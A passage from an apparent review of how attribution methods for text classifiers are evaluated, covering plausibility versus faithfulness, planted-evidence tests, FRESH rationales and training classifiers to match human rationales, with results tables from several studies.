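Zaman and Belinkov measured faithfulness without deletion. They gave a multilingual model an English sentence pair and its translation, computed attributions for both, and matched the words of the two versions. Their measure was the average rank correlation between the matched scores, over translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The idea follows from a rule that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in earlier work, that a technique is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs in different ways.

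| Technique | Mean average precision (e-SNLI) | Correlation across languages (XNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, norm | 0.653 | 0.57 |
| Input times gradient, norm | 0.651 | 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.15 |
| Embedding alone, norm | 0.437 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.04 |

The paper concludes that different techniques are best for plausibility and for faithfulness. Its table shows this, but the top two plausibility scores differ by only 0.002, and the two columns come from different models and datasets. Occlusion is better evidence of a gap between plausibility and faithfulness, because it agrees well with people but has almost no consistency across languages.

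A method can also do well on this test without showing what a prediction depended on. The norm of a word's embedding (the embedding row) can't show that, but it has the second-highest correlation in the study, presumably because a word and its translation have embeddings of similar length. A list of opinion words in five languages would also do well, because it would score a word and its translation alike. LIME may do badly partly because it is noisy, since each of its attributions comes from a small random sample of altered texts. Jacovi and Goldberg had noted that consistency is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

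### Texts with planted evidence

Overlap with marked tokens can test faithfulness if the researcher knows which tokens the model must have used. To create such a case, Zhou and colleagues replaced the labels of 12,000 beer reviews with random ones. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the others. No other word had any connection with the label, so a classifier that ignored the articles could expect an accuracy of 50%. Their classifier reached more than 97% on 1,000 test reviews, which would be practically impossible without using the articles.

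The articles now replace the human rationale. An attribution that misses them is wrong, regardless of what people would think of it. The toy task with damaged translations used the same principle, but in that task the researchers left the original words in as possible clues.

Attention failed the test because articles received only 8.6% of it, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% on average. This probably doesn't mean that the classifier ignored them. The weights apply to vectors that already include information from nearby words, as top-layer attention weights in a transformer do, so a large weight on the noun after "the" could partly reflect the article.

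Zhou and colleagues made a harder version in which the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were chosen at random. When the second half was the informative one, its articles received 12.0% of the attention on average. The uninformative articles, which were almost equally common, received about 12.6%, so someone reading these attributions would have picked the wrong words as often as the right ones.

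For text, the study tested attention and models that select words before classifying. It tested gradients and LIME only on images. A single planted cue is also much simpler than the evidence in a real review, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. A technique that passes could still fail on natural text. Zhou and colleagues recommend running this kind of test before using an attribution technique to look for unknown shortcuts.

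Any of the overlap metrics would work on such texts if the planted tokens were treated as the rationale. An AUC near 0.5 would then show that the attribution technique had failed, because it ranked the planted tokens only about as well as chance.

### Classifiers that see only the explanation

Another approach is to build the model so that its explanation can't leave out anything it used. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) propose a three-stage design called FRESH. First, a model learns the task from full texts, and an attribution technique scores each token's importance to that model. Next, an extractor selects a short snippet, either the highest-scored tokens or the unbroken span with the highest total score. Finally, a new classifier learns the task from the snippets alone and makes the final predictions.

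The attribution in the first stage doesn't need to be faithful. The final classifier receives only the snippet, so its output can't depend on any other text, even if attention is a poor guide to what the first model used. The drop in F1 varies. With 30% of each film review, the best version had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. With 20% of each sentence in SST, it had 0.81, compared with 0.90.

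The guarantee doesn't cover why the extractor chose a snippet or how the classifier used it, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier may also ignore most of the snippet, as Zhou and colleagues found in related models that train the extractor and classifier together. In the reviews with uninformative articles, the selected words often included those articles and missed some of the informative ones.

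An extractor could even make the decision itself. For example, it could read the whole review, predict the label, and pass on a comma if the review is positive or a full stop if it is negative. The classifier would only have to learn this code, and the snippet would truthfully show everything the classifier saw. FRESH does not reward the extractor for inventing such a code, but the scores it uses to choose words come from a model that has read the full text, so the choice of words could still leak some information about the label.

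Jain and colleagues had people judge plausibility. For 100 texts from each of two datasets, three annotators per text tried to predict the label from a snippet, and rated their confidence and how easy the snippet was to read. The table gives the accuracy of their majority vote.

| Source of the snippet | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, unbroken span | 0.92 | 0.69 |
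| FRESH, separate tokens | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random, unbroken span | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Random, separate tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On film reviews, people did better with the FRESH snippets than with random ones, and rated the unbroken spans about as readable as human rationales. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, their accuracy was only 0.04 higher with an unbroken span from FRESH than with a random one. With 100 texts, each accuracy has a standard error of almost 0.05, so this difference could be chance. The classifier did almost as well on MultiRC with the snippets (F1 of 0.67) as with full texts (0.68). The snippets were faithful in the limited sense on both datasets, but clearly useful to people only on film reviews. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two properties can occur together but aren't necessarily correlated.

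ERASER's baselines provide similar evidence. DeYoung and colleagues consider a model inherently faithful if it selects text and then classifies that text, and for such models they reported only agreement with human rationales. The two-part model that had a token F1 of 0.81 on FEVER had only 0.15 on Movies, though it still classified the reviews with an F1 of 0.86. Agreement was low partly because the model could select only whole sentences, while annotators marked phrases. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want the claim of inherent faithfulness tested like any other.

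### Why plausibility still matters

A faithful explanation is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call their own earlier demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They divide explaining into two steps, the first of which, causal attribution, identifies what led to the output. The second, social attribution, is what people take the explanation to mean about the model's behaviour, much as they would interpret a person's reasons. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if the causal account is accurate and the model behaves as people would expect from it.

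The classifier that adds up weights for "not" and "good" fails this requirement. Its attribution is accurate, but readers who see both words highlighted will assume that "not" reverses "good", because that is how they use the words. FRESH can fail in the same way, since people who see a snippet will assume that it contains the classifier's reasons and that the classifier understood it.

People can help test an explanation by predicting the model's behaviour instead of marking the right tokens. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that social attribution can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. To guard against that, people's expectations have to be compared with the model's actual behaviour. One such test asks people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. *Reliable and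 Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related test for explanations in ordinary language, in which people use an explanation to predict how the model behaves in other cases.

Such a test would catch the misunderstanding in the "not good" example. People who had seen the highlights would predict that the classifier labels "not bad" positive, and they would be wrong. The test needs a control group without highlights, because people can often guess a classifier's output from the text alone. It also has to score everyone's guesses against the model's output rather than the correct label, or the heat map of random content words would pass again.

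### Large language models

The studies that report both kinds of scores cover BERT, similar models and older ones. Large language models usually output text instead of a label, so both tests have to change. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) still evaluates plausibility and faithfulness separately. It attributes a sentence in the model's output to sentences in its input. To test faithfulness, it prompts the model again with only the selected sentences, or with everything except them, and a second model judges whether the new text still supports the original output sentence.

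Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every technique, because language models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. This is another case of the OR problem, with the model's memory as the second source. If a model is asked to summarize a well-known person's life, it may take the birth date from the prompt the first time, then supply the same date from memory after the sentence containing it is removed. The unchanged output wouldn't show that the model didn't use the sentence the first time.

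Other tests for these models don't use human rationales. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures how the outputs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models change when parts of the input change. On two question-answering datasets, combining attributions into a graph improved faithfulness over a simpler method in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for this kind of evidence, though the doubts about altered inputs also apply to it.

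There is some evidence that faithfulness and agreement with human rationales can go together in large models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites a 2024 study in which attributions were both more faithful and closer to human rationales than the explanations models gave when prompted. But because this compares attributions with another kind of explanation, it doesn't establish that attribution techniques with higher AUC or average precision are more faithful than other attribution techniques.

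## Training a model to agree with human rationales

If a classifier's attributions disagree with human rationales, developers can try to change the classifier with explanation regularisation, which trains it on the rationales as well as labels. They hope it will then base its labels on the words people marked. After this training, its attributions can score much higher on AUC, average precision and recall at k. But because the training rewards agreement with the rationales, a higher score could mean that the classifier relies on different words than before, or only that its attributions have changed.

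### The added loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising a classification loss, which is low when the correct labels get high probabilities. Explanation regularisation adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The explanation loss measures how far an attribution differs from the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. The guided technique is the one that produces the attribution for the loss, and any other technique is non-guided. A guided technique has to be differentiable so that gradients of the loss can be used to adjust the model. It also has to take little compute, because training computes an attribution for every text many times. Attention weights and input times gradient meet both conditions, but LIME does not.

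The explanation loss is often the mean absolute error between the attention weights and the rationale. Attention weights sum to one, so the rationale must be scaled to sum to one too. In the sentence about the wonderful acting, the three rationale tokens each get a target of 1/3 and the other seven get 0. The invented attribution from the earlier calculations, scaled the same way, gives "wonderful" 0.29, "truly" 0.13 and "acting" 0.08. Its mean absolute error is 0.10, compared with 0.14 for equal weights on all ten tokens.

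This loss is stricter than the ranking metrics. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three rationale tokens give an AUC of 1.00 but a loss of 0.03, because the target requires equal weights. Another loss, order loss, only requires every rationale token to outscore every other token, which is the same as requiring an AUC of 1.

### The claim that guidance helps on new data

The argument for explanation regularisation is that people's reasons apply more widely than accidental patterns in one dataset. A classifier that learns from film reviews to rely on "wonderful" should do better on product reviews than one that relies on a director's name. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the main evidence. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on SST and measured its accuracy on reviews from other sources. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over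 three training runs.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Input times gradient, mean absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 |

KL divergence is another measure of how far two sets of weights differ. Accuracy hardly changed on SST but rose by up to seven points on Movies. The order loss, which is closest to what AUC measures, lowered accuracy on all three new sources.

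The largest gains are also the least certain. On Movies, the classifiers trained only on labels had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs. Two runs near 94 and one near 82 would give about the same average and spread, so a single bad run could account for much of the gain.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the annotated rationales with marks on every word that appears in a general list of sentiment words. With input times gradient and mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8 with the word list and 94.8 with the annotations. The annotations had given 95.5 in the first comparison, apparently with the same setup, so the two kinds of marks performed about equally well. The benefit on new reviews may therefore come from emphasising sentiment words in general rather than from learning why a particular text deserves its label. The word list did worse than the annotations on texts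 edited to change their label and on tests of specific language skills.

Joshi and colleagues estimated that half an hour of marking rationales improved results on new sources as much as 24 hours of labeling additional sentences. They hoped that guidance would make the classifier follow human reasoning, but their main results measure accuracy, which can't show on its own whether the classifier did so.

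### Checking with techniques outside the loss

Ferreira and colleagues tested that assumption. They trained a version of BigBird on 6,920 SST sentences, with 15 runs for each setting, and guided it with top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient. They then compared the human rationales with attributions from those three methods, ALTI and two versions of DecompX. One version of DecompX stops at the vector that enters the classification head, and the other continues through the head to the logit.

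Top-layer attention is a local technique, because it describes what happens in a single layer. The other five are global techniques, which follow contributions through all or most of the model.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on film reviews from Movies and IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. Only Movies came with human rationales, so they prepared rationales for the set of 50 Yelp reviews. They marked five other reviews by hand, had a Llama 3 model mark the 50 from those examples, and corrected its marks where necessary.

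The first experiments used joint training, which minimises the sum of the two losses. The table gives AUC on SST, scaled from 0 to 100.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX, with head | DecompX, without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
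| Joint, rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input times gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised its AUC from 35.6 to 78.6, its average precision from 39.8 to 76.7 and its recall at k from 32.0 to 67.9. DecompX with the head hardly changed on AUC (58.5 and 58.4), average precision (59.8 and 59.5) or recall at k (51.4 and 51.2). The higher attention scores are therefore not enough to conclude that the classifier had learned to use the words people mark.

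ALTI is the exception among the non-guided techniques. Its score rose from 59.0 to 64.5, which is nearly six standard errors, so the rise isn't noise, but it is small compared with attention's 43 points. On the 50 Yelp reviews, ALTI rose only from 66.2 to 67.4, which could be chance.

Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether the attributions had changed in ways that AUC would miss. For each technique, they correlated the token rankings of guided classifiers with those of classifiers trained on labels only. For every technique except attention, guiding attention changed the rankings about as much as changing the random seed of a label-only run did.

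### How attention can change on its own

Guiding attention raised agreement with human rationales, measured by AUC, in the top layer but left it about the same in the layers below. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss, because training lowers the loss without changing which words the classifier uses.

This can happen in a two-layer classifier that relies only on "but". Suppose that in the first layer, the extra token from which the model predicts the label collects all its evidence from "but". The residual connection then carries this evidence past the second layer's attention. If the vectors that attention adds in the second layer contain nothing about the label, the attention weights there don't affect the output. Training can then put a third of the weight on each of "acting", "truly" and "wonderful". The explanation loss falls to zero and attention's AUC reaches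 1.00, but every prediction stays the same and still depends on "but".

In real classifiers, a high weight on the position of "wonderful" can also bring in information from "but", because each top-layer vector mixes information from several tokens.

Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it combines the attention weights of both layers. If the other tokens attend only to themselves in the first layer, rollout gives "but" a score of 0.25 and each rationale token 0.17. Lowering the score of "but" further means changing the first layer, where the classifier gets its evidence. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with gradients. A loss on top-layer attention can change the lower layers only through the vectors that determine the top-layer attention weights, whereas a loss on rollout depends directly on the attention weights in every layer.

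Rollout isn't a fully independent check, because it includes the attention weights that the training changed. In this example its AUC is 0.86, and it would have been 0.43 if the second layer had also attended only to "but". The AUC doubled without any change in what the classifier relies on. ALTI's layer matrices also depend on attention weights, which may explain part of its rise.

### Forcing the explanation loss down

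Joint training with rollout or input times gradient barely changed even the guided attributions. To find out how low the explanation loss could go, Ferreira and colleagues trained models on that loss alone. For rollout, the loss fell to 0.032, compared with 0.064 under joint training. For attention, it fell to 0.030, compared with 0.040 under joint training.

Joint training did not fully minimize the explanation loss because the two losses conflict. The researchers had chosen settings by classification loss, with $\lambda$ between 0.6 and 1.4. When they tried values up to 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum but the classification loss rose, more for rollout than for attention. This is a problem for the claim that human rationales help a classifier learn its task, because if they did, lowering one loss should help lower the other.

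They then used constrained training, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a bound near its minimum. The next table gives the AUC on SST for these models and for two models trained on the explanation loss alone.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX, with head | DecompX, without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
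| Constrained, attention guided | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input times gradient guided | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| Explanation loss only, attention guided | 89.0 | 29.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Explanation loss only, rollout guided | 81.1 | 89.4 | 72.9 | 88.2 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

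When rollout was guided, all six techniques agreed much better with human rationales. The score for DecompX without the head rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and agreement improved throughout the model instead of only in the top layer. When attention was guided, DecompX stayed near its starting score however low the explanation loss went. A low explanation loss therefore doesn't ensure that other techniques will agree better with human rationales if the guided technique is local.

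The non-guided techniques can also contradict each other. As attention guidance gets stronger, from labels only to joint training, constrained training and the explanation loss alone, ALTI's score rises from 59.0 to 64.5, 68.3 and 78.2, while the score for DecompX with the head falls from 58.5 to 58.4, 57.6 and 52.0. A researcher who checked only ALTI would have reported that guiding attention works. Checking several non-guided techniques is safer than checking one, especially if some don't depend heavily on the guided quantity.

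The model in the last row of the table never learned to classify anything, yet ALTI has an AUC of 88.2 and DecompX 83.3. Even DecompX with the classification head has 77.1, although a loss on rollout can't train the head, which presumably kept its random starting weights. High agreement across non-guided techniques can therefore show that the marked tokens reach the output, but not that the model uses them to choose the right label.

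The change also carried over only partly to other texts. On the 50 Yelp reviews, constrained rollout guidance raised DecompX without the head from 60.3 to 67.9, much less than on SST. On Movies, rollout itself improved from 49.6 to 62.8, but attention rose only from 70.0 to 71.1 and input times gradient from 58.1 to 59.3.

### What happened to classification

The next table gives the F1 for the labels, averaged over 15 runs.

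| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention guided | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout guided | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, input times gradient guided | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention guided | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout guided | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
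| Constrained, input times gradient guided | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint training with attention improved the average F1 on all four new sources, but only the gain on Yelp exceeded two standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer bad runs. On Movies, for example, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

Joshi and colleagues found a gain of 5.7 points on Movies with input times gradient and mean absolute error, but the same combination gained 0.1 points here. One study measured accuracy and the other F1, but these should be close on Movies, which has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The study with more runs probably gives the more reliable estimate.

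Joint training with rollout improved F1 on new sources about as much as joint training with attention did, even though it barely changed any of the attributions. If these small gains are real, they probably did not come from the model relying more on the marked words.

Constrained rollout guidance, which changed the attributions most broadly, lowered F1 on every dataset, including from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDB and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon. Those two drops are at least four standard errors, but the drop on Movies could be chance. With input times gradient, only about one run in three reduced both losses, and results on Movies varied by 15 points.

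Constrained attention guidance raised attention's AUC to 87.6 without improving classification. Its F1 was below the label-only average on three of the four new sources, although the paper's overview of results lists it as improving F1 on new data.

The lower F1 doesn't show that relying on people's reasons makes a classifier worse, because some of the loss may come from the choice of rationales and training target. An algorithm derived the SST rationales from ratings of phrases, and Carton and colleagues found that models performed poorly when given these rationales in place of the full text. The target for rollout also gives every marked token the same weight, so an article inside a marked phrase counts as much as the adjective. Ferreira and colleagues suggest studying how much added plausibility is desirable, and in which layers and attention heads.

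They also tested whether plausibility could help choose among finished classifiers, and found that it couldn't. Neither the AUC of the attributions on SST nor F1 on SST showed a clear correlation with F1 on other sources. On Movies and the Yelp reviews, plausibility didn't predict F1 even when both were measured on the same texts. With 15 runs per setting, a correlation must be above about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so a weaker relationship is possible.

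Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task and one pretrained model, though they think the results are unlikely to differ on other tasks.

### Training on rationales without an attribution in the loss

One way to avoid hacking is to leave attributions out of training. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) give the classifier the human rationale as a separate input, along with random selections of tokens from the original text. They add a loss that is low when the correct label's logit is higher for the rationale than for the random selections. If the logit is 2 for the rationale and 1 and 0 for two random selections, the loss is 0.41. Raising the rationale's logit to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17.

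They kept the language models frozen and trained only the final classification layer. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained a series of classifiers with different weights on the two losses, then picked one with a good balance of accuracy and plausibility. The table shows how some of the chosen classifiers differ from classifiers trained on labels only, using LIME as the attribution technique. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. The sign of sufficiency is reversed, so higher is better for both tests of faithfulness.

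| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Large | −0.73 | +2.51 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| HateXplain | Weighted word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movies | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
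| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

On HateXplain, accuracy fell as plausibility rose, and the drop was large for the model based on word counts. Resck and colleagues argue that such a trade-off is unavoidable, because a model with a fixed architecture can't agree more with rationales without moving away from its best classification loss. This is true of the training losses, but accuracy on new texts can still rise, and in five of the nine main comparisons both accuracy and AUPRC improved. The gains are mostly small, and some of the improvement may come from selection, because the researchers chose the classifiers by looking at test results.

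They report that attributions with room for improvement gained more. About half of the HateXplain attributions for DistilBERT already had an AUPRC of 1, and the rest improved by 3.3 points on average. Splitting the texts by starting score exaggerates the effect, because chance alone tends to raise scores that started low and lower scores that started at the maximum.

LIME and SHAP are both non-guided here, meaning the model wasn't trained on their attributions, so such training can't explain the higher scores. The improvement still depends on the attribution technique. For the same DistilBERT classifier on tweets, AUPRC rose by 1.3 points with LIME and 4.8 with SHAP.

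The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. Sufficiency usually improved, but the added loss trains the classifier to give confident answers from rationales alone. The classifier may have become better at classifying fragments, which would improve sufficiency even if it still used the same words in a full text. Comprehensiveness mostly fell slightly, but if the classifier had come to rely more on the top-scored words, removing them should have hurt it more. BERT-Large on HateXplain is the clearest positive case, because both measures improved with LIME and with SHAP, and AUPRC rose by 8.8 points with SHAP.

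The DistilBERT classifier's accuracy also rose by 0.47 points on new data from HatEval, another set of hateful tweets, but fell by 0.80 points on HateXplain.

Jacovi and Goldberg had objected on ethical grounds to treating more convincing explanations as a goal, since this could persuade people to accept a model's output for the wrong reasons. Resck and colleagues reply that their loss does not include attributions, so training changes the classifier's decisions without changing the attribution technique. This answers the objection only to the extent that the decisions changed in the way the attributions suggest.

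### Reducing gaps between demographic groups

Talukdar and colleagues applied rationale training to a different problem. Attributions for hate speech classifiers agree better with human rationales on posts about some groups than others. They measured AUPRC on HateXplain for posts about each of eight groups and defined the gap between groups as the highest group average minus the lowest.

Their model is a RoBERTa classifier with two additional parts. The first learns to tag the tokens that annotators marked, and adds a rationale loss. The second learns to predict which group a post is about, and adds an adversarial loss that trains the shared layers to make this prediction harder. The table shows the effect of each loss, with integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP as the attribution techniques.

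| Training | IG AUPRC | SHAP AUPRC | IG gap | SHAP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Labels and rationale loss | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Labels and adversarial loss | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three losses | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The full model roughly halved the gap, but most of the reduction came from the adversarial loss. With integrated gradients, adding only the adversarial loss narrowed the gap by 0.022, compared with 0.006 for adding only the rationale loss. The rationale loss mainly raised the average AUPRC.

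Even that smaller contribution is uncertain. The setting with labels and the rationale loss appears again in an appendix, where its AUPRC is 0.55 with integrated gradients and its gap is 0.061. By those figures, the rationale loss improved neither the AUPRC nor the gap. All the results come from a single random seed.

The evidence from SHAP is also weak, because the researchers scored only 1,400 rows with it, each pairing an annotated post with a group. Differences between the groups weren't statistically significant for any of the models, including BERT and RoBERTa trained on labels only. The reported effect sizes imply that AUPRC varies between rows with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 175 independent rows per group, eight groups with no real differences would still show a gap of about 0.05 by chance. The same post can count for several groups, which would make the chance gap smaller,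 but noise could still easily produce a change from 0.05 to 0.02. The integrated gradients result is more reliable because it covers almost 27,000 rows.

The rationale loss trains the tagger, but the study also checks integrated gradients and SHAP, which aren't part of that loss. This is better evidence than a higher score for the tagger would be. However, Talukdar and colleagues didn't remove or change any tokens to see how this affected the predictions, and they caution against confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

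### A test for changed reliance

If plausibility rises after such training, this is evidence that the classifier relies on different words only if non-guided attribution techniques and interventions on the input also show the change. Non-guided techniques can reveal that only the guided attribution changed, as DecompX did for top-layer attention. Interventions are also needed because non-guided techniques can disagree, share components with the guided one, or have high scores for a model that never learned to classify.

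A test that removes tokens to measure their effect on the classifier should remove the same tokens before and after training. If it removed each attribution's top tokens, the result could change because the classifier changed or because the attribution ranked different tokens highest. Researchers could instead remove the human rationale and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of other tokens.

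Suppose removing the rationale lowers the label's probability by 0.30 in the original classifier and 0.45 in the guided one, while removing other tokens lowers it by 0.10 and 0.25, respectively. The guided classifier has become more sensitive to any removal, but the difference between the two kinds of tokens is still 0.20, so the larger drop from removing the rationale doesn't show increased reliance on it.

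Constrained rollout guidance clearly meets the first condition on SST. Whether it meets the second is unknown, because Ferreira and colleagues ran their removal tests only on the classifier trained without rationales.

Planted evidence would avoid the problem of unnatural texts. In the beer reviews that Zhou and colleagues altered, only the articles predict the label. Researchers could mark the opinion words in those reviews as the rationale and train a classifier with guidance. If the guidance made the classifier rely on the opinion words instead of the articles, accuracy would fall to about 50%, because the opinion words don't predict the random labels. If accuracy stayed near 97% while the guided attribution had a high AUC, the classifier would still be using the articles.
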